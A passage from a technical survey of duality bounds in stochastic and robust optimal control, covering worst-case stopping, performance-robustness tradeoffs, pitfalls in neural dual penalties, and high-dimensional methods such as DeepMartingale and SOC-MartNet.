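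Let $\rho$ be the highest expected value over the set of models. Laeven and colleagues use penalties $M$ that start at zero and whose highest expected change is always zero. For any exercise rule $\tau$ and rewards $H_t$,

$$\rho(H_\tau)\le\rho(H_\tau-M_\tau)+\rho(M_\tau)=\rho(H_\tau-M_\tau)\le\rho\Big(\max_t\{H_t-M_t\}\Big).$$

The first step holds because the highest expected value of a sum is at most the sum of the highest expected values. The best penalty makes the bound exact and, under a mild further condition, gives the same value on every path.

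This argument fails for a controller that optimizes for the worst model, because the first inequality reverses when $\rho$ is the lowest expected value. Laeven and colleagues doubt that such a theorem is possible without that first step. A worst-case controller can still use the simpler bound from the previous section, which is for one fixed model.

Laeven and colleagues tested their method on a three-year call option that the holder may exercise on any of eleven dates. With a known model, their lower and upper bounds on the option's value were 7.98 and 8.07. When they let the stock's annual drift differ from the model by up to 2 percentage points in either direction, the bounds rose to 9.41 and 9.51, so a small uncertainty about drift adds about 18% to the seller's worst-case price. The gap between the bounds barely changed for this option, but for an electricity contract with five exercise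 rights, uncertain drift widened it from 2.3% to 5.5% of the lower bound.

An earlier method in *Optimal Stopping Under Uncertainty in Drift and Jump Intensity* also uses duality and simulation to obtain an upper bound. Laeven and colleagues point out that its dual formula does not give the same value on every path and that it cannot handle several exercise rights.

Belomestny and Krätschmer (2014), in *Optimal stopping under model uncertainty*, also take the highest value over models, but their sets of models need not allow a backward calculation. One example lets the adversary multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. The resulting value for a payoff $Y_\tau$ is the average of its highest fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and they prove that

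$$\sup_\tau\max_Q\mathbb{E}_Q[Y_\tau]=\inf_x\,\sup_\tau\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\max(x+Y_\tau,0)}{\alpha}-x\Big].$$

For each number $x$, the right-hand side is an ordinary stopping problem in the nominal model, so an ordinary martingale penalty gives an upper bound. The user then searches over both $x$ and the penalties. This avoids the problem with non-rectangular sets described earlier.

*Optimal decision under ambiguity for diffusion processes* (2011) treats worst-case stopping for one-dimensional systems with uncertain drift. It reduces the problem to one ordinary stopping problem and one Dynkin game, in which two players each decide when to stop. Nobody seems to have published information relaxation bounds for distributionally robust control with continuous actions, such as the trader's problem with an uncertain noise distribution.

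### What protection costs when the model is right

A robust policy can't beat the optimal nominal policy when the nominal model is correct. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, calculate how much worse it performs. Their system has random noise plus an adversarial disturbance with limited average power. The controller that minimises cost is an H-infinity controller whose level $\gamma$ depends on the adversary's power limit and on the noise.

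The scalar example from the discussion of H-infinity control shows the size of the loss. With unit-variance noise and no adversary, a controller with gain $K$ has an average cost per period of

$$\frac{1+K^2}{1-(1-K)^2}.$$

| $\gamma^2$ | Gain | Average cost without an adversary | Increase over the optimum | Worst cost per unit of disturbance energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | – | 3.62 |
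| 20 | 0.641 | 1.620 | 0.1% | 3.43 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 0.4% | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 3.4% | 2.74 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 1.731 | 7.0% | 2.48 |
| 2 (limit) | 1 | 2.000 | 23.6% | 2 |

At $\gamma^2=10$, the worst-case ratio is 10% lower than without an adversary, while the ordinary cost is only 0.4% higher. The last step, from $\gamma^2=3$ to the limit, lowers the ratio by another 19% but raises the ordinary cost by about 16%.

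For large $\gamma$, the change in the gain is roughly proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. The ordinary cost is flat around its minimum, so the extra cost is roughly proportional to the square of this change, or $1/\gamma^4$. Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the extra cost that both shrink at this rate for linear systems in general, under certain conditions on the system and $\gamma$.

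Their bounds also indicate for which systems protection adds a lot to the control cost. The upper bound grows when the controls can barely move the state in some direction, and the lower bound grows when disturbances can easily move the state under the nominal controller. In a two-variable example, the control acts directly on one variable and reaches the other only through a coupling. Weakening the coupling widened the gap between the robust and nominal controllers' costs.

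They also simulated a linear model of a Boeing 747 in flight. Under ordinary Gaussian noise, the nominal controller, designed without an adversary, did best, and theirs performed comparably. When the mean of the noise varied slowly over time, their controller outperformed the nominal controller, a pure H-infinity controller and a mixed design. It also did best against the worst-case disturbance, as expected. These tests changed only the disturbance and kept the aircraft model correct.

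The $\gamma^{-4}$ rule depends on a smooth optimum, which many problems lack. In the coin bet, the best stake stays at 1 as the worst possible chance of winning falls from 0.5 towards 0.4, so the agent loses no nominal value by protecting against a wrong model. Below 0.4 the best stake drops to 0, and the agent gives up the entire nominal value of 0.2.

For neural-network policies, the reward lost in exchange for protection is harder to measure because nobody knows the nominal optimum. On two of the RARL tasks, the best adversarially trained policy earned more reward than the best ordinarily trained one even without disturbances, so ordinary training must have fallen short of the nominal optimum there. The experiments therefore can't show how much reward an optimal controller would have to give up for the same protection.

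## Whether a computed bound can be trusted, and whether training finds a tight one

Weak duality is a theorem about exact quantities, which a computer can only approximate. It draws $N$ noise paths, searches for good actions $\hat a^{(i)}$ on each, estimates the penalty, and reports

$$\hat D=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\{G\big(\hat a^{(i)},\xi^{(i)}\big)-\hat z\big(\hat a^{(i)},\xi^{(i)}\big)\Big\}.$$

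A computed bound can differ from the true dual bound because the search missed the best actions, because the estimated penalty $\hat z$ is wrong, or because the sample of paths was unusual. Some of these errors only loosen the bound, but others can put it on the wrong side of the true value, making a policy look closer to optimal than it is.

### When the solver misses the best actions

The proof of weak duality compares a real policy with the best list of actions on each path. If the solver returns a worse list, the reported number can fall below $V^*$.

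In the coin bet, a stake $a$ between 0 and 1 earns $a(x+0.2)$, and the true value is 0.2. Let the state after the toss be $s=ax$, and suppose that training has produced a generating function $W$ with $W(-s)=-W(s)$ and

$$W(s)=2s-1.25\,\max(0,\,s-0.2)\quad\text{for } s\ge0.$$

ADRL's networks can represent this function exactly because their ReLU activation, $\max(0,\cdot)$, makes them piecewise linear. The penalty is $x\,W(a)$, which is feasible because it averages zero for any stake chosen before the toss.

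After a win, the agent nets $1.2a-W(a)$, which falls from 0 to $-0.16$ as the stake rises to 0.2, then rises to 0.2 at a full stake. After a loss, the agent nets $-0.8a+W(a)$, which peaks at 0.24 for a stake of 0.2. The exact dual bound is the average of the two maxima, 0.2 and 0.24. This gives 0.22, which is valid and fairly tight. But a solver that starts at a stake of 0 and only moves uphill stays at 0 after a win. Its average is $(0+0.24)/2=0.12$, well below the true value.

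The reward itself is linear in the stake, so the penalty created this trap. The same can happen in the execution problem. If the price-impact matrix $A$ is symmetric and positive definite, the total payment along a known path is

$$\tfrac12\bar R^{\top}A\bar R+\tfrac12\sum_t a_t^{\top}Aa_t+(\text{terms linear in the orders}),$$

where $\bar R$ is the list of total purchases. This is strictly convex in the orders, so without a penalty every local minimum is global. A neural penalty can destroy the convexity, and Chen and colleagues use a local solver designed for smooth functions.

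The trader minimises cost, so missing the inner problem's minimum makes the lower bound too high. The reported 607.47 could therefore exceed the correct dual bound, and even the optimal cost. The greedy policy's cost of 621.08 comes from a separate simulation and does not depend on the inner problem. But the claim that no other policy could improve on that cost by more than about 2.2% is in doubt.

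Restarting the solver helps in the coin bet. With $k$ random starting stakes, the reported bound averages $0.22-0.1\times0.2^k$, which is about 0.219 for three starts. With 200 order sizes, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to the best solution. *Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* therefore treats its computed dual values as diagnostics unless the numerical errors are known to leave the bound valid.

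Training can make this problem worse because it changes the weights to lower the reported value, and a penalty can lower that value either by being tighter or by trapping the solver.

Some problems avoid this difficulty because they can be solved exactly once the random path is known. In optimal stopping, there are only $T+1$ possible stopping times, so a computer can check them all. *Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control of Air-Conditioning Systems with Delayed Activation* (Bayer, Tempone and Wilkosz, 2026) studies a system that an operator can switch on or off every hour and that takes an hour to warm up. The operator can't affect the weather, so once the weather path is known, a short backward recursion can find the exact optimum by tracking only whether the system is on and how long it has been running.

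### Estimating the expected value inside the penalty

For a neural network, the expected value of $W$ inside the penalty usually has no formula, so ADRL averages 2,000 simulated draws. Suppose the draws are independent of the noise path and of the weights, and that the estimated penalty $\hat z$ is right on average for every fixed list of actions. Then on each path

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\{G-\hat z\}\,\Big|\,\xi\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[G-\hat z\,\big|\,\xi\big]=\max_a\{G-z\}.$$

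Estimating the penalty from random draws makes the bound looser but still valid. The agent can pick actions for which the draws happen to understate the penalty, so sampling errors raise its average reward. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the average. Brown and Smith also note that simulated penalties give looser bounds.

The coin bet shows the size of the effect. With the ideal penalty $ax$, the exact calculation subtracts the mean of a fresh toss, which is zero. If the average $\hat m$ of $n$ simulated tosses is used instead, the agent nets $a(0.2+\hat m)$ and stakes 1 whenever $0.2+\hat m>0$.

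| Simulated tosses per path | Average dual bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 0.201 |
| Exact mean | 0.200 |

With a single draw, the bound is no better than with no penalty. It still never falls below the true value, provided that the solver finds the exact maximum for the estimated penalty and the draws on a path stay the same while it compares actions. The draws must also be new, because the weights may have adapted to errors in the draws used to train them.

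Quadrature replaces the random draws with fixed points and weights, so its error is the same every time and does not average out. If a quadrature rule put the mean of a fresh toss at $-0.05$ instead of 0, the agent would net $0.15a$ on every toss. The bound would be 0.15, which is too low, but it would look reliable because its variance would be zero.

Bayer and colleagues use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which is exact for polynomials of Gaussian noise up to a certain degree. Their approximate value function is the smaller of two fitted polynomials, one for each switch setting. This is generally not a polynomial, so they treat their gap only as a diagnostic.

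For 24 hourly decisions, the sampling error in their results is larger than the estimated gap. The policy's estimated cost on independent test paths was 344.31 and the dual estimate was 343.82, so the gap is 0.49, or 0.14% of the cost, with a standard error of 2.21. Even with perfect quadrature, a 95% confidence interval would extend to about 4.8, or 1.4% of the cost. They also used these diagnostics to choose the polynomial degree, which could make the gap look smaller than it is if they used the same paths for choosing and testing.

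### What the gradient theorem assumes

Errors in the gradient cannot invalidate a bound, because any weights give a feasible penalty. They affect whether training makes the bound tight.

Chen and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate is unbiased under two assumptions besides the unique inner solution. Rewards and dynamics must be bounded and also Lipschitz, meaning they change at most in proportion to changes in the state and action. The permitted actions must form a convex, closed and bounded set.

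The execution problem does not meet these conditions as stated. The trader pays price times quantity, so the payment's sensitivity to an order is the price, which has no upper limit if the shocks are Gaussian. If the trader can also sell, order sizes have no limit either. Both failures look fixable. If selling is forbidden, no order can exceed the total to buy, and cutting off extreme shocks would bound the prices over 20 periods. Even without a cut-off, swapping the gradient and the average should only require the maximised reward's sensitivity to the weights to have a finite average.

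ReLU networks cause a harder problem. ReLU meets the Lipschitz condition in the proof sketch by Chen and colleagues, but the envelope argument also requires the penalised reward to be differentiable in the weights at the chosen actions. The best actions often lie exactly on a network's kinks, where differentiability can fail.

In the example above, the best stake after a loss is 0.2, where the slope of $W$ changes. If the position of this kink is a trainable weight $k$, the best stake after a loss is $k$ and the agent nets $1.2k$, so the true derivative with respect to $k$ is 1.2. The envelope formula differentiates the network with the stake held fixed at $k$. Standard software sets the derivative of ReLU at its kink to zero, so the formula gives 0, or 1.25 if rounding puts the stake slightly above $k$. Both values are wrong even though the inner solution is unique.

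This can stop training early. For $k$ between 0.36 and 1, the agent stakes nothing after a win, and the exact bound is $0.6k$. Moving the kink back towards 0.36 would tighten the bound, but the formula gives a gradient of zero after both wins and losses. SPSA avoids this error because it solves the inner problem again at each perturbed set of weights. A smooth activation function would also help. In the execution experiment, the bounds tightened during training despite any such errors.

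### A cost that depends on the next shock

The price-times-quantity cost also conflicts with the theory's standard set-up, in which the reward $r_t(s_t,a_t)$ is known once the controller acts. The trader pays a price that includes a shock arriving after the order. When the reward is uncertain in this way, Brown and Smith build the ideal penalty from the current reward plus the value of the next state. They leave out the reward only when it is already known at the time of the decision, but ADRL's penalty always leaves it out.

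Suppose a trader must buy one share over two periods, starting from a price of 10. Each order permanently raises the price by its own size, and each period adds a shock of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal probability. The best policy buys half a share each time, at an expected cost of 10.75. If the inner problem uses the prices actually paid and the exact value function as $W$, the lower bound is 10.625. With no penalty, the bound is 10.6875, which is closer to the optimal expected cost.

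The trader pays the first shock on the whole share however it splits the order, so knowing this shock in advance doesn't help. Penalising that knowledge only gives the trader a new way to gain. Knowing the second shock does help, but no shares are left to buy when it arrives, so the value function contains nothing that would penalise knowing it.

The repair is to replace each price in the cost with its expected value given the order. This does not change the expected cost of any real policy, and the exact value function then gives 10.75 on every path. Chen and colleagues state their objective in terms of the price actually paid and don't say which version their inner problem uses. If it uses the price paid, their lower bound is still valid, but training could not make it exact.

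### Convex in the penalty but not in the network's weights

The dual bound is convex in the generating function $W$, for the same reason it was convex in $c$ in the coin bet. So if $W$ is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, every local minimum over the weights is global.

Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012), in *Pathwise Optimization for Optimal Stopping Problems*, turned this fact into an algorithm. With $K$ basis functions and $S$ sampled paths, finding the best weights becomes a linear programme with $K+S$ variables, and the computing effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of paths. According to the theory, the bound is good when some weighted sum of the basis functions is close to the value function, though its quality also depends on the horizon and on how predictable the process is.

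Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2013), in *Bounds for Markov Decision Processes*, apply pathwise optimisation to general control. They prove that its bounds are at least as tight, on average over the states of interest, as those from approximate linear programming, an older method that looks for a weighted sum satisfying a Bellman inequality in every state. But they warn that the inner problem can be as hard as the original one, even though the search for weights is convex.

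They also identify a class of problems in which both levels are convex. Suppose the dynamics are linear, $s_{t+1}=Fs_t+Ha_t+w_t$, the costs are convex, and $W(s)=s^{\top}\Gamma s$ for a symmetric matrix $\Gamma$. The penalty for that step is then

$$2\,w_t^{\top}\Gamma\,(Fs_t+Ha_t)+(\text{terms that do not depend on the actions}).$$

On a known path the state is linear in the earlier actions, so the whole penalty is linear in the actions and the inner problem stays convex. The execution model has linear dynamics and a total payment that is convex in the orders, so a quadratic $W$ would give an inner problem that standard solvers can solve to the global optimum. Desai and colleagues had already applied pathwise optimisation to an execution problem in a 2011 working paper, but the ADRL experiment does not include that method as a comparison. When selling is forbidden, the true value function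 is not quadratic, so a network might give a tighter bound, though the quadratic bound would be easier to trust.

With a network, the bound is no longer convex in the weights, because the network's output is not linear in them. Suppose a two-layer network for the coin bet computes $W(s)=\phi_1\phi_2s$, so the penalty is $cax$ with $c=\phi_1\phi_2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give $c=1$ and the exact bound of 0.2. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the bound is 0.6. The gradient is also zero there, so training that starts at that point never changes the weights.

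Chen and colleagues do not prove that training converges to $V^*$. Existing approaches to such guarantees use more structure. For example, *A Stochastic Optimization Approach to Control-Affine Optimal Control Problems* (2026) studies a related dual problem that stays concave because the variable is the unknown function itself, and explores conditions under which stochastic approximation converges.

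### An exact bound from the wrong value function

Even the best possible penalty would not guarantee a good policy, because parts of $W$ that the greedy policy needs can cancel from the penalty, as explained earlier.

*Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* contains a more extreme case. A controller steers a linear system with quadratic costs but sees the state $x$ only through noisy measurements, which it can make more precise at an added cost. The paper proves that a generating function of the form $A_t\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, where the expectation reflects the controller's uncertainty about $x$, gives an exact dual bound. The coefficients $A_t$ don't depend on how costly measurements are, although this affects both the optimal cost and the best choice of precision.

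A greedy policy based on this function would choose the lowest-cost, least precise measurement. The expected value of $x^2$, averaged over the possible measurement results, is the same at any precision, so greater precision appears to bring no benefit. The function therefore gives a perfect bound but a useless measurement policy. A good policy does not imply a tight penalty either, so the paper optimises the dual function separately from the policy.

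### Repairing the bound

For convex problems, the linearised penalties of Brown and Smith described earlier, known as gradient penalties, guarantee an inner problem that a solver can handle. Let $\hat a$ be the actions that some non-anticipative policy takes on the path, and let $g_{t+1}$ be the gradient of $W_{t+1}$ with respect to the actions so far, evaluated at $\hat a$. Apart from terms that do not depend on $a$, the penalty is

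$$z_\nabla(a,\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(g_{t+1}-\mathbb{E}_t[g_{t+1}]\big)^{\top}(a-\hat a),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the expectation given the noise up to time $t$, and the product covers only actions up to that time. This penalty is feasible for the same reason as before, and because it is linear in $a$, a concave reward stays concave.

The bound stays exact if $W=V^*$ and $\hat a$ comes from an optimal policy. If the actions are unconstrained, the penalised reward then equals the reward minus its tangent at $\hat a$, plus a constant. A concave function minus its tangent is highest where the two touch, so the agent with foresight chooses $\hat a$. The bound is also exact when the actions are constrained. If $W$ has kinks, as a ReLU network does, any choice of gradient at a kink gives a valid bound, but only some give an exact one.

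In the kinked coin example, linearising $W$ around a policy that stakes 1 gives the penalty $0.75ax$, plus a term that averages to zero. With this penalty, the bound is 0.225 instead of 0.22, and any solver will find it. *Information relaxations, duality, and convex stochastic dynamic programs* applies gradient penalties to airline seat sales and to inventories with delivery delays and lost sales, and finds that some simple policies are nearly optimal.

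The same step could test ADRL's result. Linearising the trained networks around the greedy policy would turn each inner problem into a convex quadratic programme. If the lower bound stayed near 607, local solutions would no longer be a reason to doubt it.

If the inner problem is not convex, one can replace the best reward found on each path with an upper bound on the true maximum. A convex relaxation, which enlarges the set of possible solutions to make the problem convex, gives such a bound. *A Generic Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for $\ell_0$-Penalized Problems with Supplementary Material* (2025) describes a standard way to get a valid bound even if the solver stops before converging, which is to evaluate the relaxation's dual objective at any feasible point. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) also uses weak duality to distinguish a proven bound from an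 optimum that a solver merely reports.

The best way to fix errors in the expected values is to make the penalty exactly feasible again. Bayer and colleagues could still use quadrature to compute the policy, but use fresh random draws for the final bound. Their inner recursion would remain exact, so by Jensen's inequality the extra noise could only loosen the bound on average.

The final average must also be computed on paths that training has not used. Suppose an adversary chooses $c$ in the coin bet to minimise the average over ten recorded tosses, then reports that same average. If a share $\hat p$ of the tosses were wins, the reported bound is $0.4\min(\hat p,1-\hat p)$. This bound never exceeds 0.2 and averages about 0.15, because the adversary has overlearned the recorded tosses. On new tosses, the penalties it usually picks ($c=0.8$ or $c=1.2$) give the correct average of 0.2. ADRL's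 moving averages avoid this error, as explained earlier, but a stronger test would be to freeze the final penalty, draw many new paths, and report a confidence limit, such as the average plus 1.64 standard errors for a one-sided 95% limit.

Where an error remains, a known limit on its size is enough to correct the bound. Suppose the solver comes within $\delta$ of the maximum on every path, and no real policy has an expected penalty above $\varepsilon$. The proof of weak duality then gives

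$$V^*\le\mathbb{E}[\hat D]+\delta+\varepsilon.$$

Wei, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Featurized Occupation Measures for Structured Global Search in Numerical Optimal Control*, prove a similar result for control without noise. Their certificate is a function $v(t,x)$ that should satisfy one inequality at every time, state and action, and another at the final date. If it violates them by at most $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_T$, then

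$$v(t_0,x_0)-(T-t_0)\,\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T$$

is still a lower bound on the optimal cost. This formula does not contain the number of state variables, but finding the largest violation may be hard when there are many of them.

When the gap is small, such corrections can be as large as the gap itself. In the air-conditioning study, an error of 0.02 in each of the 24 hourly expectations could shift the bound by 0.48, about as much as the estimated gap.

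## Whether the adversarial methods scale with dimension

"High-dimensional" has meant different things in different tests. In the execution and storage problems described earlier, the controller picks ten or more continuous actions at every date. Other researchers have trained bounds for an option on 100 stocks, where the only decision is when to exercise, and have certified portfolios of 50 assets in a market whose state is little more than the investor's wealth. A method that works with 100 prices may still fail with ten continuous actions. The experiments with learned disturbance adversaries used a few standard robots of fixed size, so they don't show how the required computation grows with dimension.

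### Penalties for stopping problems

Ye and Wong (2025), in *DeepMartingale*, train a neural penalty for optimal stopping. The holder of an option on $d$ stocks may exercise it at any one of the dates $t_0,\dots,t_N$ and then receives $g(t_n,X_{t_n})$, where $X_t$ is the list of prices. Any martingale $M$ that starts at zero gives an upper bound on the option's value:

$$V^*\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{0\le n\le N}\big\{g(t_n,X_{t_n})-M_{t_n}\big\}\Big].$$

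The inner problem is to pick the largest of $N+1$ numbers, so a computer can solve it exactly for any number of stocks. It can also do this by working backwards through the dates. If $U_n$ is the best penalised payoff from date $n$ onwards and $\xi_n=M_{t_{n+1}}-M_{t_n}$, then $U_n$ is the larger of $g(t_n,X_{t_n})$ and $U_{n+1}-\xi_n$.

The penalty is exact too. Ye and Wong divide the time between two exercise dates into $K$ short steps and set

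$$\xi_n=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} z_n(t_k,X_{t_k})\cdot\Delta W_k,$$

where $z_n$ is a neural network with $d$ outputs and $\Delta W_k$ is the Brownian shock over the next step. The network computes its output from prices that precede the shock, so each product averages zero whatever the weights are. Unlike ADRL's penalty, this one contains no expected value to estimate. If the market is complete, the network's output also tells the option's seller how much of each stock to hold as a hedge.

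Training runs backwards from the last date and draws 8,192 new paths at every step. When the payoff is never negative, Ye and Wong minimise the mean square of the path-by-path bound instead of its mean. The mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, so this also favours penalties that give the same bound on every path. In the coin bet, $c=0.8$ and $c=1$ both give a mean bound of 0.2, but their mean squares are 0.08 and 0.04, so minimising the mean square gives $c=1$.

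### What the polynomial theorem guarantees

Ye and Wong prove that the lowest bound over all network weights converges to the option's value as $K$ grows. This result puts no limit on the size of the networks and assumes bounded activation functions. For ReLU networks, which they use in the experiments, they also prove how large the networks have to be. For any accuracy $\varepsilon$ up to 1, there are networks with at most

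$$c\,d^{\,q}\,\varepsilon^{-r}$$

non-zero weights whose bound exceeds the true value by at most $N\varepsilon$, with at most $c\,d^{\,q}/\varepsilon$ short steps between exercise dates. The constants $c$, $q$ and $r$ do not depend on $d$, so the size grows polynomially with dimension, whereas a grid grows exponentially.

The theorem treats the number of exercise dates as fixed and gives no values for $q$ and $r$. If $q$ were 6, going from 10 stocks to 100 would multiply the size limit by a million.

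It also requires that small networks can approximate the payoff and that networks with random weights can reproduce how prices move from one time to another. The first condition is easy to meet for an option on the highest of $d$ prices, since a ReLU network can compute a maximum with a number of weights proportional to $d$. The Lipschitz constants of the drift and volatility, which bound how strongly each reacts to the state, may grow only as $(\log d)^{1/2}$ and $(\log d)^{1/4}$, respectively. These limits keep standard error estimates polynomial in $d$, because the estimates grow exponentially with the square of such a constant and $e^{c\log d}=d^{\,c}$.

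Ye and Wong state that geometric Brownian motion, the price model in their benchmark, meets these conditions, but the volatility condition as written seems to exclude it. The condition uses a norm that adds up the effects of all $d$ shocks. In this model the total is $(\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_d^2)^{1/2}$ for volatilities $\sigma_i$. With the benchmark's volatilities, it triples from about 1.3 for 10 stocks to 3.8 for 100, while $(\log d)^{1/4}$ rises by only 19%. The proof may be repairable, since the ordinary Lipschitz constant here is the largest volatility. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, which drift back towards a mean, don't have this problem when their volatility is constant.

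Even where the theorem applies, it says only that good weights exist. Gradient descent may not find them.

### Measured bounds with up to 100 stocks

The benchmark option pays the amount by which the highest of $d$ stock prices exceeds 100. The table gives upper bounds on its value when every stock starts at 100. For comparison, it includes a method by Guo, Langrené and Wu that trains upper and lower bounds together. Ye and Wong made that method's networks larger as the dimension grew, as they did with their own. The reference intervals are 95% confidence intervals from Becker, Cheridito and Jentzen.

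| Stocks | No penalty | Guo, Langrené and Wu | DeepMartingale | Reference interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.68 | 19.88 | 20.06 | 19.77–19.83 |
| 10 | 152.15 | 105.88 | 105.84 | 104.83–105.37 |
| 20 | 201.82 | 153.88 | 151.66 | 149.48–150.05 |
| 50 | 286.99 | 285.91 | 231.02 | 227.25–228.61 |
| 100 | 367.94 | Out of memory | 307.32 | 301.92–303.84 |

DeepMartingale's upper bound was 0.3% to 1.3% above the top of the reference interval across all 24 combinations of dimension and starting price, and the excess was not much larger with 100 stocks than with two. The reference method was therefore tighter in every case. It first trains a stopping policy, then computes the upper bound by nested simulation, which starts further simulations from points along each path. DeepMartingale avoids the nested simulation and provides a hedge.

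At 50 stocks, the method of Guo, Langrené and Wu did hardly better than no penalty. DeepMartingale's result proves that a much better penalty exists, so training probably failed to find it. Ye and Wong suggest that the optimisation stayed close to its starting point.

They also tried to measure how the error grows with dimension. With network size and training held fixed from 2 to 10 stocks, the excess over the reference value grew roughly as $d^{1.15}$ to $d^{1.24}$, depending on the starting price. These exponents partly reflect changes in the option. Its value rises slightly more than fivefold over this range, so the relative error hardly changes. The volatilities also differ, running from 8% to 40% with five stocks but from 15% to 60% with ten.

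Ye and Wong used the fitted exponents to decide how fast to increase the number of short steps, the network width and the amount of training. However, they lowered the exponent to 1.07 so that the 100-stock runs would fit in 40 GB of graphics memory. If all three grow at that rate, the total arithmetic grows roughly as $d^{4.3}$, because the arithmetic in each layer is proportional to the square of its width. The 100-stock runs still finished within the study's 24-hour limit.

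### Switching between regimes

*Duality and DeepMartingale for High-Dimensional Optimal Switching* extends the method to a controller that moves a system between several modes of operation, or regimes, and pays for each switch. Every regime $j$ has its own martingale, with increments $\xi^j_n$. If $F^j_n$ is the reward from spending the next interval in regime $j$, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the cost of switching from $i$ to $j$, the inner problem has the recursion

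$$U^i_n=\max_j\big\{F^j_n-\ell_{ij}-\xi^j_n+U^j_{n+1}\big\}.$$

Three regimes and twelve decision dates allow 531,441 sequences of decisions, but the recursion compares only nine options per date. This works because the controller's choice of regime does not affect the price path. The extension proves strong duality if switching directly between two regimes always costs less than going through a third. It also proves a polynomial theorem like the one for stopping.

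In its main test, the upper bound differed from the value of a separately trained switching policy by roughly 0.1 at every dimension from 2 to 100. This difference was about 1.7% of the policy's value with two stocks and 2.9% with 100, where the value is smaller.

However, this problem does not become much harder as stocks are added. The reward is constant in one regime, depends on the average price in another, and depends only on the prices of the first and last stocks in the third. The average of many independent prices barely fluctuates, so with 100 stocks the decision depends mostly on those two stocks. The option on the highest price is a better test of dimension because any of the stocks may end up highest.

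### An adversary that looks for errors in a value function

Cai, Fang and Zhou (2024), in *SOC-MartNet*, use min-max training for another purpose, which is to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Their adversary neither disturbs the system nor penalises foresight. It looks for places where a candidate value function violates the equation. For a controller that minimises cost, the equation is

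$$\partial_t v+\mathcal{L}v+\min_{\kappa}H\big(t,x,\kappa,\partial_xv,\partial^2_{xx}v\big)=0,\qquad v(T,x)=g(x),$$

where $\mathcal L$ describes the part of the dynamics that the action $\kappa$ does not affect, $H$ contains the rest of the dynamics and the running cost, and $g$ is the final cost. Finding the minimum separately at every time and state would be expensive when there are many actions. Cai and colleagues train one network $u$ for the control and another for the value function $v$.

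They simulate paths $X_t$ of the uncontrolled part and define

$$M_t=v(t,X_t)+\int_0^t H_s\,ds,$$

where $H_s$ is $H$ evaluated along the path with the action $u(s,X_s)$. If $v$ is the true cost of following $u$, then $M$ is a martingale, and its expected next change is zero in every state. One can test this without computing a conditional expectation, because it means that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(t,X_t)\,(M_{t+\Delta}-M_t)\big]=0$$

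for every bounded function $\rho$ of time and state. The adversary is a network that supplies $\rho$, and it tries to make the left-hand side as far from zero as possible. Ideally, training therefore solves

$$\min_{u,v}\int_0^T\mathbb{E}[H_t]\,dt\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_\rho\Big|\int_0^{T-\Delta}\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(t,X_t)(M_{t+\Delta}-M_t)\big]dt\Big|=0 .$$

The objective makes sense because of the constraint. If $M$ is a martingale, its mean is constant, so $\int\mathbb{E}[H_t]\,dt$ equals the average of $v(0,X_0)$ minus the average final cost on the uncontrolled paths. That final cost does not depend on either network, so minimising the integral minimises the average cost of following $u$.

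To see why $\rho$ must vary with the state, suppose that $X_t$ is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$, and that $M$ rises by 0.1 on average from $1$ and falls by 0.1 from $-1$. Weighting these changes by a constant $\rho=1$ gives an average of zero, which does not reveal the error, while weighting them by $\rho(x)=x$ gives an average of 0.1.

A poorly trained adversary therefore makes a bad value function look correct, much as a weak disturbance adversary makes a fragile policy look robust. The method gives no bound on the true value function, since its approximation may lie above or below it, and the error can be measured only where another method supplies the answer. One could still use $v$ as a generating function and compute a dual bound afterwards, as Laurière and Yang do with a value function trained in another way.

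The method is fast because the simulated paths don't depend on the networks, so training can handle all time points in parallel. Direct training has to trace the effect of each action through every later state. Cai and colleagues report results in up to 10,000 dimensions with fewer than 6,000 training steps, although the paper's introduction gives 2,000. Both dimension figures are far higher than those for the dual methods, but they are the numbers of variables in an equation that the method solves approximately.

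If actions affect volatility, $H$ contains the second derivatives of $v$, and in 10,000 dimensions there are 100 million of them. A derivative-free successor to SOC-MartNet avoids computing them. The average change in $v$ over a short simulated step reflects the first and second derivatives of $v$, so the loss can use only the values of $v$.

SOC-MartNet assumes that the value function is smooth, which Cai and colleagues justify by requiring noise in every direction of the state. The trader's problem lacks this noise because the ten amounts still to buy change only through the orders. The uncontrolled paths must also reach every state that the optimal policy would visit. To achieve this, Cai and colleagues suggest starting the paths at random points around the real starting point, $x_0$, or generating them with a rough initial policy. Random starts cover a small neighbourhood of $x_0$ poorly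 in high dimensions. For example, with 10,000 coordinates and a variance of 0.01 in each, nearly every starting point is about 10 units from $x_0$.

### From a value gap to the distance from the best policy

A policy with a small primal-dual gap loses little reward, but its actions may still be far from optimal. In *From Value Bounds to Policy-Distance and Active-Face Certificates*, Huh (2026) works out how far from optimal they can be for an investor who rebalances a portfolio at fixed dates under constraints such as a ban on short selling.

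The upper bound comes from classical portfolio duality. The adversary sets a price $H$ for final wealth on each path, such that no permitted strategy starting with wealth $x_0$ can end with wealth $X$ worth more than $x_0$ on average, so $\mathbb{E}[HX]\le x_0$. Then, for any $y>0$,

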